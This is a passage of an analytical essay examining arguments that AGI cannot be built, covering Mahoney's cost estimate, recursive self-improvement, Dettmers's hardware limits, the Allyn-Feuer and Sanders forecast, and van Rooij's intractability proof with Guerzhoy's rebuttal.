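They also predicted that conversation machines would miss puns and would respond to an urgent cry for help with a routine question. Language models do still have trouble with puns. In 2025 Alessandro Zangari and colleagues replaced the punning word in sentences with one that made no joke, and the models often reported a pun anyway. Tech Policy Press reported in October 2026 that eight US state attorneys general were suing OpenAI, alleging among other things that ChatGPT had assisted or failed to discourage suicide. OpenAI says it has industry-leading protections for young users. If the allegations are true, this failure is much more serious than missing a pun. Yet chatbots also recognise many emergencies and direct people to help, so these are failures of reliability. People sometimes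 miss puns and mishandle emergencies too, as Rapaport says.

Landgrebe and Smith left creativity out of the book because they found the topic too difficult. In 2024 they wrote that machine learning cannot be genuinely creative because the people who build a system are responsible for its output. By that reasoning, a composer's teachers would be responsible for the composer's music.

Landgrebe and Smith hold that machines will never have consciousness or a will of their own, but a machine might do intellectual work without either. They also say that nobody can engineer a machine that looks after young children in a playground or silences a heckler with a witty reply. No robot today can be left in charge of a playground. Language models can write witty replies, but that doesn't show they could be funny on the spot in front of a crowd.

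No one has built a robot that could live as a crow does, finding food and avoiding danger in places its makers never saw, so the claim about crows still holds for bodies and survival. But Landgrebe and Smith presented the crow as a lower standard than human intelligence, one that machines would already fail to meet. Machines have instead done far better at mathematics, programming and conversation, which no crow can do, than at foraging.

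## Matt Mahoney's estimate that AGI needs billions of people and vast funds

Matt Mahoney, a computer scientist who specialised in data compression, thought people could build AGI but that it would cost about a quadrillion dollars. He expected it to come from a worldwide network of specialised programs drawing on the knowledge of billions of people. He thought the obstacle was the amount of knowledge and computing power required, which no small team could supply, while Landgrebe and Smith think it is a lack of mathematics.

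Mahoney's estimate was also for something much bigger than the machine Goertzel wanted to build. In a later message to the AGI list, he explained that the quadrillion dollars would pay for several billion human-level intelligences, enough to do all the world's work. He granted that cheaper routes might exist, so his cost estimate does not rule out AGI, even in practice.

### A network of specialists

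A compression program shrinks a text by predicting what comes next, because a good prediction leaves less to record. In *The Future of AI*, Mahoney (2025) recalls that this led him to propose in 1999 that a machine needs only to predict text to pass the Turing test. The idea looks much better now than it did then. In 2000 he wrote what he calls the first neural-network text compressor fast enough for practical use.

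Mahoney's 2008 design for AGI grew out of his 1998 master's thesis, in which he simulated an index spread across many computers. Each computer, or "peer", would cover only a narrow subject and keep track of which other peers covered related ones. He explained in July 2011 that the system would look to users like an email program without a "to" box. People would post messages to a public pool, and the network would deliver them to any person or machine interested in them.

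He called the rules for passing messages CMR, for competitive message routing. Roughly, they work like this:

1. Someone writes a message in ordinary language. Their computer adds the time and a digital signature, so that others can check who sent it, and passes it to other peers.
2. A peer that receives the message discards it if it is a duplicate, or if the peer is already on the list of senders. This stops messages from going round in circles.
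3. Otherwise the peer compares the message with those it has stored from its neighbours, and forwards it to the neighbours whose messages are most closely related. The measure is mutual information, meaning how much one message helps to predict the other.
4. A specialist program or an interested person replies, and the reply travels in the same way.
5. The user's own peer ranks what arrives, using the user's past messages to guess what is relevant.

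Mahoney said that even if each peer sent two copies of a message to others at random, the time needed to reach everyone would grow only with the logarithm of the number of peers. Thirty doublings produce about a billion copies. Peers that chose their targets well would do better, because others would give their messages preferential treatment.

Mahoney assumed that the average message has negative value because reading it takes time. Peers would therefore compete for a reputation for sending useful messages. Peers with a good reputation could charge to rank a message higher, a form of advertising, and this income would give their owners a reason to take part.

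One correspondent objected that similarity is a poor guide to usefulness, because someone who posts a question does not want hundreds of posts like it. Mahoney called this a good point and said peers would have to be smart about what they accepted. But judging whether one message is a good answer to another is a large part of what makes AGI hard. Mahoney left the choice between OpenCog, text compression and other methods of doing this to the market. His protocol was a way to connect intelligent specialists and did not include a method for building them.

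Abram Demski, another correspondent, doubted that the design would stop large companies from dominating. Mahoney answered that anyone could set up a peer, just as anyone can start a blog. He had wanted to keep a few companies and governments from controlling what people see online. In 2025 he wrote that he now worried about a few billionaires controlling it, but that it was too late.

AI companies went on to build large general-purpose models instead of a network of independent specialists, but the idea still has supporters. In *The Agent Network*, van der Schaar proposes that AI agents belonging to different people and organisations should compete and cooperate in a shared economy.

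### Where the quadrillion comes from

Mahoney made his estimate in 2013. According to his 2025 account, most of the money would go on collecting a gigabit (10^9 bits) of knowledge from each person as fast as people can speak or type. *Issue 28* of the newsletter *Import AI* (Clark, 2017) lists the other main requirements from Mahoney's essay on the cost of AI. The last column divides them among ten billion people.

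| Requirement | Whole system | Per person |
|---|---|---|
| Computation | 10^26 operations per second | 10^16 operations per second |
| Memory | 10^25 bits | 10^15 bits |
| Input and output | 10^19 bits per second | 10^9 bits per second |
| Rate of collecting knowledge | 7 × 10^10 bits per second | 7 bits per second |

The memory in Mahoney's estimate comes to about one bit for each connection in a human brain, using a high estimate of their number. English text carries roughly one bit per letter once a good program has removed everything predictable, so seven bits per second is about the speed of a fast typist. An Nvidia H100, a 2022 chip, performs about 10^15 operations per second and costs around $30,000. At that price, the hardware alone would cost about $3 quadrillion, so Mahoney's total requires chips to become much cheaper.

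The cost of the knowledge depends on how long people would take to supply it. With a world population of seven billion, the arithmetic is:

- 10^9 bits ÷ 7 bits per second ≈ 1.4 × 10^8 seconds, or about 40,000 hours per person
- 40,000 hours × 7 billion people = 2.8 × 10^14 hours
- $10^15 ÷ 2.8 × 10^14 hours ≈ $3.60 an hour

The cost therefore reaches a quadrillion dollars if an hour of the average person's time is worth about $3.60, which is plausible for the whole world, including children and retired people. But 40,000 hours is twenty years of full-time work, and everyone alive would have to do it.

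Changing one input at a time gives very different totals:

| Change | Cost of the knowledge |
|---|---|
| None | $1 quadrillion |
| An hour costs $15 | $4.2 quadrillion |
| Only 1% of each person's knowledge is needed | $10 trillion |
| Only 10 million people take part | $1.4 trillion |

The last two changes matter most because people have so much knowledge in common. Millions of drivers know the same traffic rules, so collecting those rules from every driver would be wasteful. But a machine that replaced a particular bookkeeper might also need to know which customers always pay late, and perhaps nobody else knows that. No one has measured how much of the world's knowledge is held by only one person, and the total could easily change by a factor of a hundred depending on that amount.

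Calculating what AGI would be worth gives a similar number. The world produced about $77 trillion of goods and services in 2013, and roughly half of that went to workers. An investor who wanted a 4% return would pay close to a quadrillion dollars for a machine that did $39 trillion of work every year, forever. At 8%, they would pay half as much. But this calculation estimates the most that AGI could be worth to its buyers, not what it would cost to build, so the match between the two numbers does not confirm either.

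### Can a program improve itself in a closed box?

Recursive self-improvement (RSI) might be a much cheaper route to AGI. A small team could write a modest program that made itself more intelligent, then used its new intelligence to improve itself again. Yampolskiy (2015) quotes the best-known argument for RSI, by the British mathematician I. J. Good. Good argued that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that surpassed people at every intellectual activity could design even better machines. He concluded that people would never need to invent anything else once they had built one.

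In June 2008, Mahoney (2008) asked the members of SL4, in *Is there a model for RSI?*, for a simulation, however simple, of recursive self-improvement in which programs worked out for themselves how to improve. Genetic algorithms did not qualify, because the programmer supplies the test that decides which versions survive. Stuart Armstrong offered a model but admitted, in a message that Mahoney quoted, that it was crude and not a proper solution.

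Mahoney gave two main reasons to think that none would be found. He argued that an agent that could reliably produce or test a more intelligent agent would already be that intelligent, and that a computer program cannot output a program of greater algorithmic complexity than its own.

The algorithmic complexity of a program P, written K(P), is the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs P. Suppose that a program P₀ rewrites itself *n* times without any outside information, ending up as Pₙ. Anyone could recreate Pₙ by running P₀ and stopping after *n* rewrites, so a description of P₀ together with the number *n* is enough to describe Pₙ:

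K(Pₙ) ≤ K(P₀) + K(n) + c

Here *c* is a small constant, and K(n) is at most slightly more than log₂ *n*. A million rewrites therefore add only a few dozen bits.

The mathematics is sound, but complexity measures how much information a program contains, not how well it performs. In 2017 DeepMind's program AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, starting from the rules and random moves. After four hours it was stronger than Stockfish, then one of the best chess programs. Computers usually generate "random" numbers from a short seed, so the original program, the seed and the number of training steps would in principle be enough to recreate the trained program. Training therefore added very little complexity, even though it made the program superhuman at chess.

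AlphaZero also shows what is wrong with Mahoney's other reason. The program could always tell who had won, even when it played badly, because checking a result is often much easier than achieving it. Mahoney could fairly reply that general intelligence has no test as clear as winning at chess. He had pointed out that nobody knows how to test for an IQ above 200. AlphaZero did not improve its own method of learning, so its self-improvement in a closed box was not the runaway kind that Good described.

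That September Mahoney posted a draft paper with a definition of RSI and a self-improving program that he called rather trivial. In the exchange that followed, Denis, another member of SL4, argued that a program that rewrites itself is essentially the same as one that changes its data (Denis, 2008, *A model of RSI*). Mahoney agreed, saying that by his own definition RSI was the same as an ordinary program with a goal that would do better with more time.

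He then suggested that true RSI must use no outside information that was not available at the start, so he did not count machine learning, education, evolution, the growth of culture or economic development. This definition makes his claim much easier to defend, but it leaves out nearly everything that has made people more capable. A participant in *Contra Anton on Kolmogorov complexity and recursive self improvement*, a forum discussion of a similar argument, points out that an intelligent program can observe the world and learn from it. Its code may stay short while the data it gathers grows in complexity without limit. AI systems that help to design their successors can read, run experiments and get corrections from people, so a limit on closed systems does not apply to them.

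Mahoney described his result differently on two occasions. In his later message to the AGI list, he said he had shown that self-improvement in a closed environment is impossible. In 2025 he wrote that he had shown "even very simple programs can recursively self improve". The two statements are compatible only if the first is about reaching human-level intelligence and the second is about trivial programs like the one he posted.

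Mahoney was right that a machine that does everyone's job has to get some facts from outside. A program with no outside input might rediscover a great deal of mathematics, but it could not find out how a particular hospital arranges its nurses' shifts. But this does not show that such facts would be expensive to get.

### The case for a small team

Goertzel, who thought a couple of dozen people could build an AGI in five to ten years, had already tried to build one with a company. In *The Webmind AI Engine* (2001), he wrote that between 1997 and 2000 he and his colleagues had turned an incomplete design for a "real AI" into detailed software plans and had written much of the code. The company ran out of money in 2001, but he was still optimistic years later. He called a 2006 talk "Ten Years to a Positive Singularity", and at a 2009 conference he said that seven years were left if people really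 tried (The New Atlantis, 2009). OpenCog's published roadmap later put full human-level AGI between 2019 and 2021.

Other members of the AGI list also thought Mahoney's figure far too high. In September 2008 Steve Richfield suggested dividing about a billion dollars among all the approaches to find out which deserved more funding. He doubted that success would take even a trillion. Ed Porter thought that several teams with hardware costing a few million dollars each could make very rapid progress within ten or twenty years.

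Mahoney replied to Richfield that "maybe the problem really is hard". He said researchers had made all the easy advances by the early 1960s, when they already had neural networks, machine translation, theorem provers and programs that played games. He thought progress since then had been mostly incremental, although Google and Microsoft had billions to spend and strong reasons to spend them on AI.

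Both sides were partly right. In 2017 eight researchers at Google published the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, so a small group could still produce an important idea. But developing that design into the models of 2026 took companies with thousands of staff and enormous data centres, not two dozen people. Mahoney had expected something like this division of labour. He said that one person had created the first versions of the web's basic protocols in six weeks, while everyone else had supplied the web's content, and he expected designing AGI's infrastructure to be a similarly tiny part of the whole effort.

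### What the knowledge has cost so far

Mahoney was right that AI would need knowledge from vast numbers of people, and he saw unusually early that neural networks could acquire it by predicting text. He had also told the list that Cyc, a database of common sense that people had been writing by hand since 1984, should not take decades to build. In a message that James Ratcliff quoted, he said statistical methods could do this "in a matter of minutes or hours".

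Yet his estimate assumes that people would still have to supply most knowledge. Billions of people had already put much of it online for their own reasons, and AI companies copied it, mostly without paying them. In one exception, Anthropic agreed in 2025 to pay authors $1.5 billion, about $3,000 a book, to settle a lawsuit over pirated copies.

The models also needed much less text than Mahoney's figures suggest. In 2024 Meta trained its Llama 3 models on about 15 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At four letters per token and one bit per letter, that is about 6 × 10^13 bits. Mahoney's plan required 7 × 10^18, over 100,000 times as much. Typing out Llama's text at seven bits per second would take about 2.4 billion hours, worth roughly $9 billion at $3.60 an hour. Writing is slower than typing, and many of the writers earned far more than $3.60 an hour. But even if their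 time was worth a hundred times as much as this estimate, the total would be less than a thousandth of a quadrillion dollars.

Companies do pay people to write examples, grade answers and demonstrate tasks, which is the closest thing to the work Mahoney had in mind. Two of the largest suppliers, Surge AI and Scale AI, had revenues of about $1 billion and $870 million in 2024. Mercor, a newer rival that recruits professionals such as doctors and lawyers, said in October 2025 that it was paying its contractors over $1.5 million a day, at an average of more than $85 an hour. That comes to at most about 18,000 hours of work a day. The companies are buying far fewer and more expensive hours than Mahoney assumed.

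Much more of the money has gone to computing. The research firm Gartner forecast in January 2026 that worldwide AI spending would reach about $2.5 trillion that year, counting hardware, software and services. According to Fortune's report on a securities filing of 2 November 2026, Anthropic alone had about $895 billion in future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure.

| Item | Amount | Share of $1 quadrillion |
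|---|---|---|
| Worldwide AI spending, 2026 forecast | $2.5 trillion | 0.25% |
| Anthropic's future commitments, from its November 2026 filing | $895 billion | 0.09% |
| Surge AI and Scale AI revenue, 2024 | $1.9 billion | 0.0002% |

These amounts overlap, so they cannot be added together. At the 2026 rate, the world would take 400 years to spend a quadrillion dollars on AI. Spending has been growing fast, but that may not continue. Storm (2026) argues in *Russell's Teapot* that important AI companies cannot recover their rising costs and that the boom will end, partly because productivity gains will be disappointing.

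So far those gains have been small across the whole economy, which is the best evidence for Mahoney's view. Fortune (2026) reported in May that Bank of America put AI's effect on productivity at 0.1% a year. The estimate is based on AI being able to transform about 20% of workplace tasks, of which only 23% are worth automating at current prices. Automation saves about 27% of the labour cost of such a task, and labour makes up about half of all costs. Multiplying these figures gives a ceiling of a little over 0.6%. Gains vary widely between types of work, and Goldman Sachs found a median gain of 30% in customer support and software work. Mahoney wrote at the end of 2025 that three years of AI had not yet noticeably affected the job market, and suggested that this made his estimate look obvious.

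Slow adoption gives Mahoney some support, but it has other explanations, including unreliable software and companies that take years to reorganise. No one has automated all human labour, so doing so could still cost a very large amount. The estimate looks much less plausible as the cost of building AGI itself. In Windows Central's *AI safety researcher says it's no longer a question of how long*, Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, says that someone with enough money for computing could build AGI today, though it would cost an insane amount. His claim leaves out the item that Mahoney thought would make up most of the cost.

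## Tim Dettmers's argument from the limits of computer hardware

Unlike Yampolskiy, Tim Dettmers, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University and the Allen Institute for AI, thinks that more computing power will soon improve AI very little. He is known for methods of running large AI models on cheaper chips. In *Why AGI Will Not Happen*, Dettmers (2025) complains that people who discuss AGI treat it as an abstract idea and forget that computers are physical objects.

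Dettmers argues from distance, energy and cost, whereas Penrose's argument requires unknown physics. Dettmers's argument could therefore show at most that AGI is practically impossible, although he writes that it will "never" happen.

### Why more computing buys less

Dettmers is mainly concerned with GPUs, the graphics processors that companies use to train and run AI models. His argument runs roughly as follows:

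1. Computation is physical. A chip can use a piece of data only after moving it to the circuits that do the arithmetic.
2. Moving data costs more over longer distances. Dettmers says the cost grows with the square of the distance. For example, a processor has several levels of fast memory, called caches, all built with the same technology. The larger ones are slower because they are further from the arithmetic circuits.
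3. Smaller transistors make arithmetic cheaper much faster than they make moving data cheaper. Engineers could easily build a chip that did 10^19 operations a second, but memory could not supply it with data.
4. GPUs therefore have few large gains left. Dettmers thinks their performance for the money peaked around 2018. Since then they have improved through changes that engineers can make only once, such as faster memory and storing numbers in 16 bits, then 8, then 4. He expects gains from better ways of linking chips together to run out in 2026 or 2027.
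5. Steady progress in AI needs exponentially growing resources.
6. Better chips used to supply much of that growth. Without them, costs have to grow exponentially instead, so scaling has "maybe one, maybe two more years" left.

To see how the last two steps work, suppose each equal improvement in AI takes ten times as much computing as the one before. If chips also come to provide ten times as much computing per dollar between improvements, every improvement costs the same. If chips stop getting better, the third improvement costs 100 times as much as the first, and the sixth costs 100,000 times as much.

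Dettmers thinks new ideas also bring diminishing returns, because most of them refine old ones. He considers the transformer close to physically optimal. He does not expect a machine cleverer than people to improve itself indefinitely, because it would face the same limits.

The computer scientist John Hennessy shares some of these concerns. In the slides for *Computational Challenges on the Road to AGI*, Hennessy (2026) notes that the time between chip generations is lengthening, while AI's demand for computing grows about twice as fast as GPUs improve. He thinks simply scaling up existing models is unlikely to achieve AGI.

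But a limit on computing power rules out AGI only if AGI needs more than that limit. Dettmers does not estimate how much AGI needs, so his conclusion does not follow even if he is right about chips.

### Robots and laundry

Dettmers defines AGI as a machine that can do everything people can, including physical work, which he calls the largest sector of the economy. This is a higher standard than being able to do all intellectual tasks. He expects robots to fall short because collecting the huge amounts of physical-world data they would need is too expensive. He also thinks that most of the jobs robots still can't do are not worth automating. For example, it takes him two minutes to unload his dishwasher, and he would rather fold his own laundry than have a robot do it badly.

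However, a robot that nobody wants to buy could still be an AGI. It is also hard to see how physical work can be the largest sector of the economy if so little of the remaining work is worth automating. Dirk Bruere, who commented on the essay, suggested automating care for elderly people and those with dementia.

In earlier forum comments, Dettmers had held AGI to a different standard, that it should respond like a competent person and make no "silly" mistakes. He thought this "physically impossible with classical computers" and gave quantum computers some chance of achieving it around 2035 to 2037. He was much less pessimistic about a machine that made stupid mistakes but solved problems better than people on average.

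Other people set a much lower standard for AGI. *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that Huang said OpenAI's Astra model had achieved AGI after training on 100,000 of Nvidia's Grace Blackwell chips. The Next Web (2026) points out that Huang is still selling those chips. Astra would not meet Dettmers's standard because it can't unload a dishwasher.

### Dan Fu on unused capacity

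Dan Fu of the University of California, San Diego, and the computing company Together AI replied within days in an essay called "Yes, AGI Can Happen". According to Together AI's *Research POV* (2025), he argues that companies waste most of the capacity of the chips they already have. Leading training runs often use only about 20% of their chips' theoretical computing capacity, and running finished models often uses less than 10%. He adds that the models of 2025 were trained on older hardware, so they were a poor guide to what the newest chips could do.

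Using every chip perfectly would therefore make training five times as efficient and running models more than ten times as efficient. But engineers could not recover all of that capacity, because chips are often idle while they wait for data, which is the problem Dettmers describes. Hennessy similarly notes in his slides that doing many operations in parallel can hide a delay in fetching data but can't overcome a limit on how much data arrives each second. Companies can also make the gain from better chip use only once. Fu's figures show that the limit is higher than Dettmers implied, but they don't rule out a limit.

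The two men debated on a podcast in January. According to the summary in Turck (2026), *The End of GPU Scaling*, Dettmers again stressed the resources needed to move data, while Fu stressed the unused capacity. They agreed that AI's effect depends on how useful it is and how widely people adopt it. Earlier that month, Dettmers had written that AI should produce more than 90% of code and text. He also said that AI had generated over 95% of the text of his essay against AGI, mostly from thoughts he had dictated. These statements do not necessarily contradict his argument against AGI, because he had never denied that AI is useful.

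His own research is a better reason to doubt his conclusion. In *My Journey Towards Coding Agents*, Dettmers (2026) describes how a small team, starting with 32 GPUs, found a cheap way to train a programming model on a company's private code. On that code, the model could match or beat the larger model that had generated its training data. He had warned in the essay that advances in software could turn AI companies' expensive hardware into a liability. If software can do that, hardware limits constrain AI much less.

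### What a 20-watt brain proves

Many readers, including several on the programmers' forum Hacker News, gave the simpler reply that the human brain shows general intelligence is physically possible. A brain runs on only about 20 watts, less than many light bulbs use.

In *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) estimate that an Nvidia H100 chip uses about 1.4 kilowatts on average, including power for cooling and other equipment. They optimistically assume that the chip does 10^15 useful operations a second. Nobody knows how many operations a second it would take to match a brain, but the estimates they discuss range from 10^15 to 10^21.

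| Operations per second to match a brain | H100 chips | Power | Multiple of a brain's 20 watts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^15 | 1 | 1.4 kilowatts | 70 |
| 10^18 | 1,000 | 1.4 megawatts | 70,000 |
| 10^21 | 1 million | 1.4 gigawatts | 70 million |

The power in the last row is comparable to that of Colossus 2, the largest AI data centre operating in September 2026. The research group Epoch AI estimates that its computing equipment could draw 946 megawatts. If the highest estimate of the brain's operations is right, and AI needs as many, all of Colossus 2 could do the work of about one person.

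The comparison is very different for a particular task. Epoch AI reported in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (2026) that a model could score 75% on a PhD-level science test for about four hundredths of a cent per question. At 7 cents per kilowatt-hour, that would buy less than 6 watt-hours, even if all of it were spent on electricity. A brain uses that much in 17 minutes, a short time to spend on a hard science question. This estimate assumes the price at least covered the electricity, and it leaves out the energy used in training.

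Brains need far less energy to learn than AI models need for training. At 20 watts, a brain uses about 3.2 megawatt-hours in its first 18 years. A comment on *Why the technological singularity by AGI may never happen* gives a similar figure as an upper limit on the minimum energy needed to train an intelligence. At the rates above, a training run of 10^26 operations on H100s would take about 39,000 megawatt-hours, roughly 12,000 times as much as the brain uses. But a company can copy a trained model as often as it likes, whereas every person has to learn from the beginning.

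The brain's existence proves that the laws of physics allow general intelligence on 20 watts, but not that engineers can achieve this in silicon. Dettmers argued in his forum comments that a silicon structure as dense as a brain would overheat, and that nobody could manufacture one anyway. He may well be right, but an AGI does not have to be as small or energy-efficient as a brain. In the essay, he suggests that human brains have stopped growing because a pregnant woman could not get enough energy from food to support a larger brain. A data centre has no such limit, and its owners can add chips if they can pay for them and find the electricity.

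### Ten probabilities

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders also think hardware is a serious obstacle, but they agree that AGI is possible and even likely. They wrote their paper for a contest run by Open Philanthropy, a charitable funder, on whether AGI would arrive by 2043. They took AGI to mean AI that does nearly all valuable human work, including physical work, for less than $25 an hour. They argue that ten things must all go right for it to arrive by then. They estimated the probability of each, assuming that the earlier ones had happened, and multiplied the estimates.

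| What has to happen by 2043 | Estimates | Combined |
|---|---|---|
| Suitable algorithms, and a way for AI to learn faster than people | 60%, 40% | 24% |
| Running costs below $25 an hour, and enough chips and power | 16%, 46% | 7.4% |
| Cheap, capable robots | 60% | 60% |
| No derailment by regulation, AI-caused delay, war, pandemic or depression | 70%, 90%, 70%, 90%, 95% | 38% |
| All ten | | 0.4% |

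The method is valid, but small changes in the estimates can greatly change the result. Ten steps with a 90% chance each would give a combined chance of 35%. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders admit that multiplying ten probabilities is "almost fated to produce low odds". The result will be misleading if the steps are treated as more independent than they are, since a world that had already invented AGI would probably try very hard to build the chips for it. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders say they allowed for this.

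Their lowest estimate was for running costs. They thought a human-level AI would have cost $250,000 to $2.5 million an hour on 2023 hardware, so costs had to fall at least 100,000-fold. They expected better chips to cut costs only 10- to 100-fold. The rest of the reduction would require an AGI that needed far less computing than they thought a brain did, which they considered possible but unlikely.

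Costs have since fallen much faster than chips have improved. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders estimated that chips' value for money improves by about 27% a year. Epoch AI found in 2026 that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score was falling about 13-fold a year, which would amount to a 100,000-fold fall in four and a half years. On the science test, the cost fell from 30 cents a question to 0.04 cents in under 18 months. These figures concern things that AI can already do, and the trend may not last, but 16% now looks much too low.

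The supply of chips is harder to judge. In *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (2026), Epoch AI estimated that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter had grown 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. This growth is still very fast, but nobody can assume it will continue until 2043. Even if both hardware steps were certain, the other eight would limit the total probability to 5.4%, so their forecast does not depend on hardware alone.

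### A year after Dettmers's essay

The evidence so far counts against Dettmers's prediction about GPUs. Epoch AI estimated in November 2026 that the world's capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in the year to mid-2026, largely because of newer chips. But Epoch AI expects that pace to slow, and Dettmers had allowed for some gains until 2026 or 2027, so the next few years will be a better test.

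Dettmers has more support on the limits of scaling. In *AI doesn't need giant supercomputers after all*, Lockwood (2026) says that Microsoft and OpenAI built a massive supercomputer to train a successor to GPT-4, but that the resulting model "wasn't very good". Lockwood, who supported a similar training effort at Microsoft, concluded that such large models were not worth the cost.

AI kept improving anyway, mainly through better algorithms. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published on 4 December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote that algorithmic progress had dominated the recent growth in models' abilities. Most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, including some that were more capable than any before them. Ho and colleagues had earlier estimated, in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*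 (2025), that algorithmic efficiency was growing about sixfold a year. At that rate, a company that bought no more chips would still gain the equivalent of ten times as much computing power about every 15 months.

Kaplan also called computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, so a shortage could slow the discovery of better algorithms. Dettmers expects good ideas to become scarcer as well. That is plausible in the long run, but he gives no reason to think they will run out before someone builds AGI.

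## Mathematical proofs that AGI cannot be learned or computed

Dettmers never estimated how much computing an AGI would need, but a group led by Iris van Rooij, a cognitive scientist at Radboud University in the Netherlands, claims to have proved that building one by machine learning would take an astronomical amount. In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) accept that human thinking may be a form of computation, and that AGI may therefore be possible in principle, but they deny that anyone can build one in practice by training a program on human behaviour. They call today's AI systems "decoys" that mislead psychologists about how people think.

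The Dutch technology magazine Computable said the result means there will never be enough computing power to reach human-level AGI through machine learning. The theorem does not support that claim, because the task it covers is much harder than learning to behave like a human.

### Dr Ingenia's task

Van Rooij and colleagues imagine an engineer, Dr Ingenia, who has every advantage. Ingenia's records of what people do are free of errors, and Ingenia can use any learning method, including ones nobody has invented yet. The formal problem, AI-by-Learning, has four ingredients:

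- A situation *s* is a string of *n* zeros and ones that describes everything relevant. More complex situations need a larger *n*.
- A behaviour is another such string, from a finite set B. The smaller set B_s contains the behaviours a person might show in situation *s*.
- The distribution D says how likely each pair of situation and behaviour is. Ingenia learns about D only by drawing samples from it.
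- K is the length of the longest program that Ingenia has room to store.

Ingenia has to find a program A, no longer than K, for which

Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s|/|B| + ε(n)

The left side is the probability that the program does something a person might do. The fraction |B_s|/|B| is the score from choosing at random, and ε(n) is a small margin above it. If 5 of 100 possible behaviours are human-like, random choice scores 5%, and 5.1% could be enough. The margin may shrink as situations get more complex, but no faster than 1 divided by some fixed power of *n*. Ingenia's method may also fail on most attempts, as long as its chance of success shrinks no faster than that.

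A method is tractable if its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of *n*, such as *n*². When *n* is 100, *n*² is 10,000, while 2^*n* is about 10^30. The Ingenia Theorem is that no tractable method solves AI-by-Learning. Van Rooij and colleagues prove only that the problem is NP-hard, so their conclusion assumes that no tractable method solves NP-hard problems. Nearly all experts believe this, but nobody has proved it.

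### How the number of rules grows

As a small example of the search, suppose there are only two behaviours, 0 and 1, and a rule assigns one of them to every situation. If *n* bits describe each situation, there are 2^*n* situations and 2^(2^*n*) possible rules. The last column of this table counts only the simplest kind of rule, which requires some bits to be 1 and others to be 0 and ignores the rest, as in "go out if it is light and not raining".

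| Bits (*n*) | Situations | All possible rules | Simple rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | 256 | 28 |
| 5 | 32 | 4.3 billion | 244 |
| 10 | 1,024 | about 10^308 | 59,050 |
| 30 | 1.1 billion | about 10^323,000,000 | 206 trillion |

A learner may not have to check all 10^308 rules one by one, which nobody could do. The textbook section *Learning as Refining the Hypothesis Space* shows that the number of examples needed depends on the logarithm of the number of rules. With 30 bits per example, about 750 examples are enough to pick a simple rule that is wrong at most 5% of the time, with 99% confidence. The learner can also find the rule quickly, by first assuming that every condition matters and then crossing out each one that an example of going out violates.

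Other rules are harder to learn. Suppose someone secretly chooses some of *n* switches, and the answer is 1 whenever an odd number of the chosen switches are on. *The subset parity learning problem* discusses a theorem that neural networks trained in small steps will almost certainly fail to learn this rule when *n* is large. A guess that is wrong about just one switch scores no better than chance, so training gives no sign that the network is close. Yet ordinary algebra solves the puzzle easily, because each example gives an equation, and slightly more than *n* equations are usually enough to find the answer. Learning can therefore be tractable even when there are many possible rules and one method fails, so Van Rooij and colleagues had to rule out every method to show that it was intractable.

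### The proof by reduction

They did this with a reduction, which shows that anyone who could solve one problem could also solve another that is already known to be hard. The hard problem here is Perfect-vs-Chance, in which the solver receives samples of strings, each labelled 0 or 1, and a promise that either some efficient program of length at most *k* predicts every label correctly, or no program of that length does noticeably better than a coin toss. The task is to decide which is true. Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that telling these two very different cases apart is intractable. Encrypted text helps show why, since it looks random to anyone without the key even though a short program produced it.

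The proof then runs:

1. Suppose that a tractable method M solves AI-by-Learning.
2. Take any case of Perfect-vs-Chance and give its samples to M, treating the strings as situations and the labels as behaviours. Let K equal *k*.
3. Test the program that M produces on fresh samples.
4. Repeat this many times and keep the program with the best score. If M succeeds only once in 10,000 attempts, 50,000 attempts will almost always include a success.
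5. If a perfect program exists, the best score will be noticeably above one half. If no program can beat chance, it will not be. The score therefore reveals which case is true.
6. All of this is tractable, so M would make Perfect-vs-Chance tractable. Hirahara proved that it is not, so M cannot exist.

None of these steps involves people. In step 2, M receives samples unrelated to human behaviour, and the proof works only if M can learn from them anyway.

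### Guerzhoy's objection

In *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (2024), Michael Guerzhoy, who teaches machine learning at the University of Toronto, identified the proof's central flaw, which is that the symbol D has two meanings. Van Rooij and colleagues use D for the distribution of human behaviour when they explain the problem, but in the proof it is any distribution that a computer can sample efficiently. The theorem therefore does not rule out a method that learns the distribution of human behaviour but fails on many others. If a method has to learn every distribution that can be sampled efficiently, the proof can work, but then it shows only that some efficient rules cannot be learned efficiently, which computer scientists have accepted since the 1980s.

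Guerzhoy tests the proof by applying it to images. If "situation" means a photograph and "behaviour" means its label, the same steps "prove" that no program can learn to label the photographs in ImageNet, a well-known collection. But in 2012 a neural network labelled them well enough to start the boom in deep learning. The steps would also "prove" that no program can learn the trivial task of separating dark pictures from bright ones.

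Programs can learn such things because the data have structure. Human chess moves obey the rules of chess, and photographs contain edges that form shapes. The 2012 network had an inductive bias, a built-in tendency to learn some rules rather than others, that suited photographs. It checked every part of a picture for the same small patterns. The "no free lunch" theorem that Hales cited implies that any such bias must do badly on some problems, but an engineer only needs one that does well on human behaviour. Guerzhoy grants that nobody may ever find such a bias, and he does not claim to have shown that human behaviour is learnable.

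One possible defence is that human behaviour includes the hard cases. Van Rooij and colleagues note that a person with pen and paper can in principle compute anything a computer can, so the records might contain people working through arbitrary algorithms. Guerzhoy doubts that people do this in such variety. They mostly follow known methods, and the training data may include both their written steps and computer code for the same methods. He accepts that no learner could predict the output of someone using a secret code, but calls this an unnatural problem. Predicting that output is also too much to require of an AGI, since another person couldn't do it without the key either.

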